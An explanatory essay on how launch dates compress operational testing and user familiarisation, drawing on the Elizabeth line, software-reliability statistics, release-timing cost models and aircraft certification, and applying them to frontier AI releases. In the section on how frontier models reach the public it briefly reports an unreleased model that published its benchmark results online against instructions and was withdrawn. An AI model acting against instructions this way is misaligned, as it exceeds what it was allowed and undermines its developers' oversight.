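# Testing and user familiarisation before AI systems are deployed, and what launch dates do to them

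## What do operational testing and familiarisation involve, and why does a launch date squeeze them?

Pre-deployment testing means trying out a system before people begin to depend on it. Engineers do it for aircraft, railways, weapons and hospital records software, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now do some of it too. Familiarisation means that users, such as pilots, signallers or nurses, learn how the new system behaves, including how it fails. Both need a nearly finished system, so they come at the end of a project, just before the launch date. If the project runs late and the launch date doesn't move, managers cut testing and training to make up the time.

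### Testing and familiarisation on a railway

The Elizabeth line, an east–west railway through new tunnels under London, shows what operational testing and familiarisation involve. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, built it through a subsidiary, Crossrail Ltd. The trains have to switch between three signalling systems along the route. The central section was due to open in December 2018 but opened in May 2022.

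In developmental testing, the builders check during development whether a system meets its specification. For the Elizabeth line, some of this took place on test rigs away from the railway. Crossrail's *Completing the Elizabeth line presentation Testing and Commissioning* (2023) recommends keeping on-site testing to a minimum, but acknowledges that some elements only show their faults on site. Dynamic testing came next. City AM's *Crossrail begins dynamic testing on the Elizabeth Line* explained that crews drove trains through the tunnels to check the new signalling, starting with two trains. Tests like these are good at finding a fault in one part, or between two parts, under conditions the engineers choose.

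Operational testing is testing of a finished system under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. Its distinction from developmental testing is sharpest in American defence procurement, where the law, as printed by govinfo, defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether typical military users can use the equipment in combat. The National Academies' *Acceptance and Testing*, a chapter on military software, says that the developer's own people usually run developmental tests in a benign setting, while an independent agency runs operational tests. Developmental tests can still be harsher. According to the National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), builders may push a component past its normal limits to learn how it breaks, whereas operational testers mostly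 keep to typical use.

On the Elizabeth line this stage had two parts. The first was trial running, which the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, called the operational testing of the railway. Operators ran trains to a timetable, starting at four an hour and building up. Crossrail's *Trial Running Explained* says the aim was to find remaining software bugs. The second part was trial operations, which ended in March 2022. Rail for London's *Joint Trial Operations Lessons Learned* (2022) records more than 150 scenarios with almost 5,000 volunteers, some of whom walked through emergency evacuations.

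A full timetable exposes problems that a single test train cannot. *Crossrail project to Elizabeth line operations* (Smith and Stuckey, 2023), an account by two of the line's operations managers, reports that complicated software made the trains unreliable, although a driver could clear most failures fairly quickly with a reset. A reset causes little disruption on an empty line, but at the planned peak of 24 trains an hour it can delay the next train, which is only two and a half minutes behind. Defence testers often meet the same effect. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) discusses a "reliability gap" between developmental and operational test results, and proposes ways to catch earlier the problems that now surface only in operational tests.

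Familiarisation is the training and supervised practice through which users learn what a system does, how it fails and how to take over. A railway can pass every technical test and still be unready if its signallers have never dealt with a stalled train in a tunnel. The first signallers and power controllers on the Elizabeth line had to qualify largely on simulators because there was no railway yet to practise on, and the maintenance staff got to know their equipment only late in the handover. Smith and Stuckey say the trial period was meant to build confidence, so that staff knew the equipment, the procedures and each other well enough to act without long deliberation. They add that nobody could schedule this confidence day by day, and that it grew unevenly.

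The railway's operators tested and practised in the same weeks. Trial operations included over 50 live staff exercises, and the railway was still so unreliable that managers worried less about inventing emergencies than about exhausting new staff. A project that cuts those weeks therefore loses both testing and practice. The original plan allowed three months for trial running and one for trial operations. Together they took 14 months, though the line was closed for part of that time to finish construction.

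### How the squeeze works

Launch dates squeeze testing and training because both come late in a project. Nobody can test a whole system until its parts exist, or practise on it until it more or less runs. When design or construction overruns, testing starts later. If the launch date doesn't move, testing and training lose all of that time.

Take a 40-week project with 30 weeks of design and construction followed by 10 weeks of testing and familiarisation. Suppose the first part overruns by 15 per cent, which would be a modest slip for a complicated project:

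- 15 per cent of 30 weeks is 4.5 weeks, so construction ends in the middle of week 35.
- The launch date is still the end of week 40, which leaves 5.5 weeks for testing and familiarisation.
- A delay equal to 11 per cent of the whole plan has removed 45 per cent of the testing.

The multiplier is the length of the earlier work divided by the length of the testing, here 30 divided by 10, or three. Each one per cent overrun in the earlier work removes three per cent of the test period, and an overrun of one third removes all of it. A plan with 35 weeks of construction and five of testing has a multiplier of seven.

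The loss is even greater than this, because testing before launch is useful only if the team has time to act on the results. Suppose a serious fault takes three weeks to diagnose, repair and retest. The team could fix anything it found in the first seven weeks of testing under the original plan, but only in the first two and a half under the shortened one. A serious fault found later would either delay the launch or remain in the released product.

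Two things make the problem worse. First, delays often become apparent late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks drew on his experience of large programming projects and observed that few of the conventionally scheduled projects he examined had planned to spend half their time on testing, but most ended up doing so. Many seemed to be on schedule until they reached system testing. Second, adding staff at this point helps little, because finding one bug often has to wait until another is fixed, and the people who are already behind have to train the newcomers.

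Managers sometimes move the launch date, but this is most expensive near the end of a project, when the full staff is on the payroll and customers have made plans around the delivery. For Crossrail, Transport for London's 2018 business plan assumed £600 million of lost revenue over five years from the late opening. A manager who takes such costs seriously is not being reckless, but the harm from cutting tests is much harder to see. A skipped month of trials, unlike a missing station, is not visible on opening day. Brooks advised reducing the task openly or rescheduling, because otherwise it would "get silently trimmed by hasty design and incomplete testing." The National Academies similarly found that American defence programme offices under cost and schedule pressure shorten operational testing and prefer tests oriented towards success.

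Crossrail went through most of this sequence. The National Audit Office concluded in *Completing Crossrail* (2019) that the December 2018 opening date, which the project's sponsors had fixed in 2010, drove much of Crossrail Ltd's decision-making and compressed the programme. According to *Semi annual construction report 19*, a monitoring report on the project, the schedule that the company reissued in February 2018 kept the opening dates and compressed most of the activities leading up to them. The company also tried testing while it was still building, and in early 2018 testers and construction workers took turns in the tunnels. But the train and signalling software was also late, so the tests gave few meaningful results, and they took time and space from the builders.

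In August 2018 the company postponed the opening. Transport for London's *Elizabeth line services through central London to start in 2019* said that delays to tunnel work and software had left less time for testing than originally planned, and that opening safely would take longer. The postponement protected testing but did some harm to familiarisation, because Crossrail's operators had recruited staff for a 2018 opening, and during the wait some lost their skills and others left.

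### How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer trains it over weeks or months and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The developer's researchers test checkpoints during training, both for useful skills such as programming and for dangerous ones such as breaking into computer networks. This is developmental testing, but unlike a railway signalling system, the model has no complete specification to test against, because nobody can write one for a model that will answer almost any request. The testers are therefore partly trying to find out what the model can do and how it behaves.

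Internal deployment usually comes next. The company's staff use the model in their own work, before or without a public release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026) reports that Claude now writes over 80 per cent of the code inside Anthropic, the company that makes it. Like operational testing, internal deployment exposes a model to real tasks, but the users are the builders and know far more than ordinary customers do. The company alone decides when to begin this step and whether to reverse it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model from its own staff because the model had published its benchmark results on the internet against instructions. OpenAI later improved its safeguards and put the model back into internal use. No law obliged it to do either, and people now disagree about how much testing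 should precede internal deployment.

At around the same time, the developer may give a few outsiders access to the model. External evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research or the British government's AI Security Institute, look mainly for dangerous capabilities and for signs that the model evades control. Selected partners, often business customers, try the model on their own work. The partners' trials come closer to operational testing than any other step before release, because people outside the laboratory are using the model for the work they would later pay to use it for. The developer generally chooses who gets access, when, and to which checkpoint. Training may continue in the meantime, so the version outsiders test can differ from the one the company releases.

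The last step is public deployment, when the developer releases the model to the general public or to any paying customer. The developer's leadership decides whether to release it, sometimes in stages that start with a small group, and normally publishes a system card, its own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Evaluators can raise criticisms but ordinarily cannot veto the release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. According to Transformer, California's law on frontier AI requires developers to explain how they weigh catastrophic risks when they decide to deploy, but sets no minimum standard for their answers. China's rules are stricter on paper and require security assessments for certain generative AI services.

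This path has no equivalent of the railway's staff exercises. A company that buys access to a model may train its employees, but most members of the public first encounter a new model on the day it is released and discover its failures by using it.

### Where AI launch dates come from

AI developers face pressure to release quickly, though they rarely have a sponsor who fixes an opening date eight years ahead. Some of the pressure is commercial. A company pays for training before release and collects subscriptions and usage fees after it, so an expensive finished model earns little while it is being tested. Google and OpenAI also hold developer conferences that they announce well in advance, and a team that has promised to present a model at one has a fixed date much like Crossrail's.

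A rival's release can also bring a launch date forward, which shortens testing even if the engineers are on schedule. An opinion article in Observer in 2026 argued that a company should not be the sole judge of whether its model is safe to release, because commercial incentives reward being first. That is an assertion about motives, but the short time that any company stays first has been measured.

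Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a capabilities index. In 2026 it counted how often the top-ranked model changed. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads lasted 98 days.

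A model that would have led for seven weeks will lead for only three if its developer holds it back for a four-week test while rivals keep to their plans. Half of the leads were shorter than the median, and a model that would have led for less than four weeks would never lead.

The count probably exaggerates the threat from competitors, however. Epoch AI treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well inside the margin of error. Its release dates also show that three of the six longest leads ended when OpenAI released a higher-scoring model of its own: o1 overtook o1-mini, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point. Customers also don't switch suppliers every time an index changes. The loss in the example depends on one company waiting while the others do not. If they all added the same four weeks, the gaps between their releases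 and the time each spent in the lead would stay the same.

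## How much testing would be enough?

A company can't judge whether a four-week test is worth a four-week delay unless it knows what it could learn from the test. Statisticians have a formula for how many trials a system must pass before its failures can be called rare, and software engineers have one for when further testing starts to cost more than it saves. The right number of weeks varies by system, but together the two formulas show what it depends on.

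### Counting trials without a failure

Let p be the probability that a system fails in a single trial, which might be an hour of flight, a mile of driving or one conversation with a chatbot. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of p choose a confidence level C, usually 95 per cent. They then run enough trials that a system with this failure rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

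(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 trials, testers need about 300 trials without a failure. At the same confidence level, n trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

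The usual target for catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems is less than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of one over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, which adds to the risk.

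To show that an AI model meets a target of one failure per million conversations, a developer would need 3 million test conversations without a failure. That is feasible, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. But if the public then holds a billion conversations a day with the model, a model that only just meets the target would fail 1,000 times a day. To show that it fails less than once a day, the developer would need 3 billion test conversations without a failure, or three days of the service's entire traffic. A test of 10,000 conversations without a failure would leave open the possibility of 300,000 failures a day. That would hardly matter if the failures were wrong dates in history essays, but even 1,000 a day would be far too many if the model were encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves.

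These figures assume that the test produces no failures. If testers see one failure and don't fix it, they need about 4.7/p trials in total for the same confidence, or about 6.3/p after two failures. Even a system that fails one-tenth as often as the target allows has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3/p trials.

### Why testing cannot reach the rarest failures

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, did this kind of calculation for flight software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement that the software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that only just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for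 a first failure to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

They then looked for shortcuts, such as extrapolating from how a program improves as engineers remove its bugs. In an earlier experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug appears more rarely than the last, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

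Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But experiments contradict the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli cite a study in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. The same objection applies to an AI developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the failure rate of the filter that screens its answers, because a strange request that makes the model fail may well make the filter fail too.

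The last shortcut is to test the system faster than it will be used. A system that receives one input a day in service, but that testers can try ten times a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement. Butler and Finelli thought this wouldn't help with flight control, where inputs arrive too fast, but AI models are closer to the one-input-a-day example. Their other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that somebody has to decide whether each output was correct, and this often takes longer than producing it. If a person needs one minute to judge each conversation, 3 million conversations take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. Developers can use another AI model as the judge, but if it misses half of the failures, the test has to be twice as long to support the same claim.

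*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

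That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. To show that driverless cars have 20 per cent fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, a fleet of 100 cars would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. More common failures need far less testing. Showing that the cars have no more reported crashes than human drivers would take only 1.6 million miles without a crash, which the same fleet could drive in a month. A few weeks of testing can therefore be enough to assess one kind of failure in a vehicle but useless for assessing another.

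### Which faults a longer test would find

Testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with records from a military-style command and control system, whose engineers repaired faults as they appeared. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the expected wait for the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had grown almost twelvefold, while the expected wait had grown less than fourfold.

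In a study published in 1984, Ed Adams of IBM traced failures in nine large software systems over many years of use. According to *Software Metrics Programs*, about 34 per cent of the known faults in each system caused a failure less than once in 5,000 years of running. Fewer than 2 per cent caused the frequent failures, those that appeared at least once in five years.

Someone who runs a single copy for ten weeks has about one chance in 26,000 of encountering a particular fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of running, and another four weeks hardly improves the odds. Once 5,000 customers are running the program continuously, one of them will encounter the fault about once a year. This is mostly reassuring, since almost no individual customer will ever see it. But the case for a longer test has to rest on faults of moderate frequency, which have a fair chance of appearing in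 the extra weeks. Very rare faults with terrible consequences need some other protection.

### What the formula takes for granted

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. A thousand test conversations that differ only in wording may amount to little more than one trial, because a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the rest well. Counting them separately makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

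It also assumes that the test inputs resemble real use. If users will ask for medical advice in a language the testers never tried, no number of conversations in English will reveal how often the model's advice is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini say that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one setting to another. A blog post from October 2026, *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced*, still calls the effect of varying user input an important question that researchers rarely study.

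The last assumption is that the system stays the same. This causes trouble near a launch date, because testing is supposed to lead to repairs. A repair changes the system and may introduce a new fault worse than the old one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only apparent way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. A strict tester would therefore start counting again after each repair. An AI developer who retrains a model after the test, or releases a later checkpoint, has the same problem, because the 3 million conversations were with a different model.

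Developers can get realistic inputs by releasing the system to a few users first. If a service with a billion conversations a day gives one user in a thousand a new model, it collects 3 million real conversations in three days. Kalra and Paddock similarly suggest pilot studies before driverless cars go on general sale. But real people suffer the failures, and developers can count only the failures that somebody notices and reports.

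### Using evidence from before the test

It seems odd to treat a program that experts have designed carefully like one that nobody knows anything about. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can account for the difference by starting with a prior belief about how often the system fails and revising it as trial results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini found that this Bayesian method generally agrees with the classical approach to within a factor of about ten, unless the prior belief is extremely strong. For an assessor who starts out knowing nothing, they calculated that after a test of length t0 without failure, the chance of a further time t without failure is t0/(t0 + t). After ten weeks without failure, the chance of another ten is therefore even, but the chance of another year is only about 16 per cent. An assessor who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, and can test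 for only a thousand, must already believe before the test that the system will run for close to a million hours without failing.

So the question is how much prior belief an assessor can justify. A method called conservative Bayesian inference asks for very little. The assessor states only a probability q that the system has no relevant fault at all, perhaps because engineers have proved parts of it correct. For everything else the method assumes the worst, which is that any faulty system fails just slightly more often than the limit p, and is therefore as hard as possible to catch. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least:

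q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n]

If q is 50 per cent, reaching 95 per cent takes about 2.9/p trials, almost as many as the rule of three requires. If q is 90 per cent, it takes about 0.75/p, so 750,000 conversations would be enough instead of 3 million. If q is 95 per cent, no test would be necessary, so much depends on where q came from.

A good track record helps less than one might expect. If a development method has produced ten products out of ten that met the very high standard, and the assessor had no view of the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product will meet it at 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Few developers have shown even one such success, and the estimate applies only if the new product resembles the old ones. Strigini was still defending the basic argument in 2025. Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange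 in which he called RAND's conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence of safety is the distance driven without an accident.

Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. I expect the cases where this works to be small programs with a narrow job. I find it hard to see how anyone could justify being 90 per cent confident, before testing a general-purpose AI model, that it has no relevant fault.

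### When to stop testing

Most software does not have to be as safe as an airliner, and its developers want to know when it is good enough to sell. In around 1980 Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto treated this as a problem of minimising cost. Their model starts with a program that contains a faults. Testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still left, so the work goes quickly at first and then slows down. If b is that rate, the expected number of faults found by day t is:

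m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

If the program has 100 faults and b is 0.05 a day, testers find about five faults on the first day and half of the remaining faults every two weeks.

The company pays c1 to repair a fault before release, c2 to deal with one after release, and c3 for each day of testing. The daily cost includes testers' wages and the sales the company loses by waiting. If it releases on day T, its total cost is:

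c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T

One more day of testing costs c3. It also finds about ab·exp(−bT) faults, each of which saves c2 − c1. Testing is worthwhile until the saving has fallen to the cost, which happens when ab(c2 − c1)·exp(−bT) = c3. Solving for T gives the cheapest release date:

T = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

Suppose a repair costs 1 before release and 20 after it, and each day of testing costs 5. Then T is (1/0.05) × ln(19), or about 59 days, which leaves about five faults and brings the total cost to about 494. A company that stops on day 30 tests for 29 fewer days but releases the system with about 22 faults, and its total cost is about 674. On day 30, one more day of testing would have cost 5 and saved about 21 in later repairs.

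Even the best date leaves some faults in the program. Finding the last five would cost more than they are worth, at least to the company. But the answer moves a long way when the costs change:

| Case | Cost of a day's delay | Cost of a released fault | Cheapest release | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 20 | day 59 | 5 |
| Rivals make delay expensive | 25 | 20 | day 27 | 26 |
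| Company pays for harm to outsiders | 5 | 100 | day 92 | 1 |
| Both | 25 | 100 | day 60 | 5 |

### Who pays for the delay and who pays for the faults

In the second row of the table, competition cuts testing by more than half, although the program is no better and testing works just as well. A manager who releases on day 27 is correctly minimising the company's costs. If delay cost 95 a day or more, the cheapest choice would be to skip testing.

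However, much of the cost of delay in a race is not a cost to society. If a company loses 20 a day in sales because customers go to a rival, the rival gains those sales. The company will still count them as a loss when it sets its launch date. If all the companies waited equally long, most of that loss would disappear.

The third row covers harm to anyone other than the company and its customers. Suppose each released fault does 100 of damage, but the company pays only 20, in repairs and refunds. The other 80 might fall on a pedestrian, or on a business whose network someone breaks into using the product. A company that ignores the 80 will stop testing too early from everyone else's point of view.

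Suppose both effects apply, so that a day's delay costs society 5 but the company 25, and a fault costs society 100, of which the company pays 20. The company releases on day 27 with about 26 faults. The total cost to everyone is about 2,840, of which outsiders bear about 2,100. If the company had waited until day 92, the total would have been about 660. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, it would test until day 60 even with its rivals close behind, which is still short of day 92 but much better than day 27.

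Researchers have since built some of these costs into the model. *Software release policies with gain in reliability justifying the costs*, for instance, adds a risk cost for failures. Failures may also harm other companies in the same business. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that public anger after a crash by an immature driverless car could stop the whole industry.

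Delay can harm outsiders too. *The Enemy of Good*, a study of automated vehicles, finds that introducing the vehicles sooner would save more lives, and that waiting until they are nearly perfect could lead to many avoidable deaths. If a product prevents deaths, 5 a day may be far too low a figure for society's cost of waiting. The model therefore shows that companies will choose the wrong date whenever their own costs differ from society's, not that they always test too little. Competition and harm that companies don't pay for both push the date earlier.

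### Where the model fails for AI

Goel and Okumoto assumed that a program has a fixed number of separate faults, and that engineers can remove each one for good. Frontier models don't fit these assumptions. The same bad behaviour can appear in response to many different requests, and developers usually correct it by training the model further, which can change its behaviour elsewhere. Repairs can cause new problems in ordinary software too. Littlewood and Strigini mention large systems that eventually reached a point where a repair was as likely to make them less reliable as more reliable. If the same is true of a model, the faults found in testing are a poor guide to how many remain.

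The formula also assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and equally expensive to miss. Adams's results contradict the first assumption. If 34 of the 100 faults in the example were too rare to appear in testing, about 37 would remain on day 59 instead of five. Most would do no harm, because hardly anyone would encounter them. But an average cost of 20 per fault is misleading if one of them could help someone cause a disaster. A company might reasonably limit what the product can do, or keep testing for that fault long after the formula's release date.

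AI companies have an argument for releasing earlier than the formula suggests. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, so correcting a fault after release may be much cheaper than it is for an aircraft. Later models of release timing allow for this, and *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time* gives a method for choosing the release and repair dates together. The argument is fair for faults that users report quickly and that do little damage in the meantime, but it does not work for irreversible harm or for a model whose files the public has already downloaded.

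Finally, somebody has to estimate a and b from the test itself. Littlewood and Strigini warn that no single model of this kind is accurate in all circumstances, although engineers can compare several against a program's failure record and learn which to trust. A test of a week or two produces very little data for that comparison. The estimates also assume that users will encounter faults at roughly the same rate as testers did. But some of a frontier model's users will deliberately search for its weaknesses, and they may far outnumber the testers.

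## What do aviation and software engineering require before release?

Aviation regulators accept a few hundred hours of test flights for an airliner whose critical systems should fail less than once in a billion hours. They can accept so little because most of the evidence comes from analysis of the design, control over how engineers develop the aircraft, experience with similar aircraft, and reports from aircraft in service. Companies that run online services often test for even less time. They release a new version to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

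### The required flight hours

Before airlines can fly a new model of aircraft, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires, among other things, flights to establish "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly. The regulations, as listed in the eCFR in June 2026, require at least 300 hours of these flights if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours otherwise. Gliders and some small, slow aeroplanes are exempt. The British rule, in the UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests*, sets the same two minimums.

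Before the FAA's test flights, the manufacturer must show that the structure meets the rules, finish the necessary ground tests and give the FAA a report on its own test flights. Once it has checked that the aircraft matches its documented design, it normally may not change the aircraft before the FAA tests it. If testers find a defect that would make further data meaningless, the flights stop until the manufacturer corrects it.

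Airlines then do tests of their own. eCFR's *§ 121.163 Aircraft proving tests* requires at least 100 hours of proving flights, on top of the certification tests, for a type of aircraft not yet proven in a given kind of airline service. These must include a representative number of flights into airports along the route. The airline may carry cargo, with approval, but no ordinary passengers. The FAA can reduce the 100 hours if it finds a satisfactory level of proficiency, but it cannot waive the required 10 hours of night flying. Since it is people who become proficient, the flights serve as familiarisation as well as operational testing. An airline also normally needs 50 hours for each kind of operation it plans with the type, and must repeat them if an alteration gives the aircraft a different type of engine or materially changes how it flies.

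An application for an airliner's type certificate is normally valid for five years, and a manufacturer that takes longer may have to meet newer safety standards. The rules allow limited use before full certification. A manufacturer that already holds a type certificate for another airliner can obtain a provisional one, valid for 12 months, once it has flown a prototype for 100 hours and the official flight tests are under way. Operators of an aircraft with a provisional certificate must keep within special limits.

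### What a few hundred hours can show

If an aircraft flies for 300 hours without a failure, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about once in 100 hours. The target for catastrophic failures is 10 million times stricter. Another 100 failure-free hours of proving flights would lower the limit only to about once in 133 hours.

Test flights help find more ordinary faults, such as a pump that overheats or a warning light that comes on for no reason. But a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 hours has only a 3 per cent chance of appearing during 300 hours of flying. Certification flights also provide little evidence of manufacturing mistakes, so manufacturers have to flight-test every aircraft they build.

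### Calculating the rarest failures

For rarer failures, engineers work from the design. They list the ways in which each system could fail, judge how bad the consequences would be, and show that the worst failures are rare enough. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can comply with a rule known as 25.1309, gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical consequence | Average probability per flight hour |
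|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion or less |

The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Engineers therefore provide backups, which let them reach very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. Suppose the aircraft would be lost only if a component failed while its backup was already broken. If inspections keep the chance of a broken backup at 1 in 1,000, and the main component fails once in a million hours, the two will coincide about once in a billion hours. A manufacturer can find evidence for both figures. For example, a fleet of 500 aircraft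 flying ten hours a day accumulates a million hours in 200 days.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that this is a poor assumption for separately written programs. Manufacturers must therefore look for common causes of failure, such as a fire that could destroy both a component and its backup. The FAA also warns that meeting the numerical limits does not necessarily show that a design complies, and that calculations should supplement engineering judgment.

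The FAA considers it infeasible to estimate how likely a crew is to make a mistake. Manufacturers may instead assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure, provided they can recognise the warning and the response does not overload them. After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress called for clearer documentation of how quickly pilots were expected to respond.

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. The FAA acknowledged in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised rule 25.1309, that its existing regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. An industry working group had recommended consistent standards in 2010. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted them in 2020, and the FAA's version took effect in September 2024. Manufacturers must now eliminate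 such hidden failures where practical, and otherwise limit how long they can last.

### How engineers assure aircraft software

Software does not wear out, but a fault in it produces the same error whenever the triggering conditions occur, so records of worn-out parts cannot predict how often it will fail. The FAA also accepts in its guidance that testers may be unable to try every state of a complex system. Manufacturers can instead rely on development assurance, which is evidence that engineers have specified, written, reviewed and tested the software as carefully as the possible damage from a failure requires.

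The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA. According to *AC 20-115D*, the FAA circular that recognises it, the standard consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Developers can also comply in other ways. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, explains that a safety assessment first assigns each piece of software to one of five levels, based on the consequences of its failure.

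Level E covers software whose failure would not affect safety, and the standard sets no objectives for it. Level D software needs tests against its main requirements, but engineers don't have to measure how much of the code those tests run. They do from level C upwards:

- At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program.
- At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways.
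- At level A, for software that could cause a catastrophe, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, but the programmer has written "or" instead of "and". A test with both conditions true gives the correct result and runs the statement, which is enough for level C coverage. Adding a test with both conditions false makes the decision come out both ways, as level B requires, and the program still passes. Level A coverage requires tests in which only one condition is true, which a careful tester might run at any level. These tests would reveal that the pilot could engage reverse thrust in mid-air.

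This criterion also keeps the number of tests manageable. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but engineers can often satisfy level A with 11 tests.

However, full coverage can't reveal that a safeguard is missing if nobody thought to specify it. It also can't show that the program fails less than once in a billion hours, which Butler and Finelli found no practical test could show. Regulators rely on the judgment, supported by the record of earlier aircraft, that software developed this strictly will be safe enough.

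### Why a modified aircraft is not certified afresh

The FAA lets manufacturers use experience from other aircraft as direct evidence for claims about equipment, if they can show that the comparison is valid. Manufacturers also have to report certain serious failures in service. If the FAA finds that an aircraft is unsafe and issues an airworthiness directive, it can require the manufacturer to submit a design change and make the details available to every operator.

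The same reasoning supports the changed product rule, section 21.101 of the regulations. A manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft must show that the change and any areas it affects meet current standards. Unaffected parts can stay under older standards, and so can affected parts if the FAA decides that the change is not significant, or that applying the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. According to the eCFR, a manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again.

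This makes sense for a wing that has flown safely for 20 years, because certifying it again would cost money and might teach engineers very little. It makes less sense if a new part changes the conditions in which an old one has to work. Under the rule, a change is therefore significant whenever the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier ones, which makes it harder to turn an old aircraft into a very different one through a series of small changes. But somebody has to notice that an assumption has failed, and Boeing's 737 MAX was a derivative aircraft certified under this system.

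When existing standards don't cover a feature, the FAA can write special conditions intended to provide an equivalent level of safety, so new technology doesn't exempt a manufacturer from scrutiny.

### What regulators propose for machine learning

Machine learning makes development assurance harder. A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, so engineers can't trace each part of that behaviour to a written requirement. Code coverage also becomes almost meaningless. Processing one camera image may run every line of a runway-recognition program, but this shows very little about whether the program will recognise a runway in fog.

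The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance proposed an incremental approach. It distinguished systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in use. The first kind is easier to certify because engineers can test the same version that will fly.

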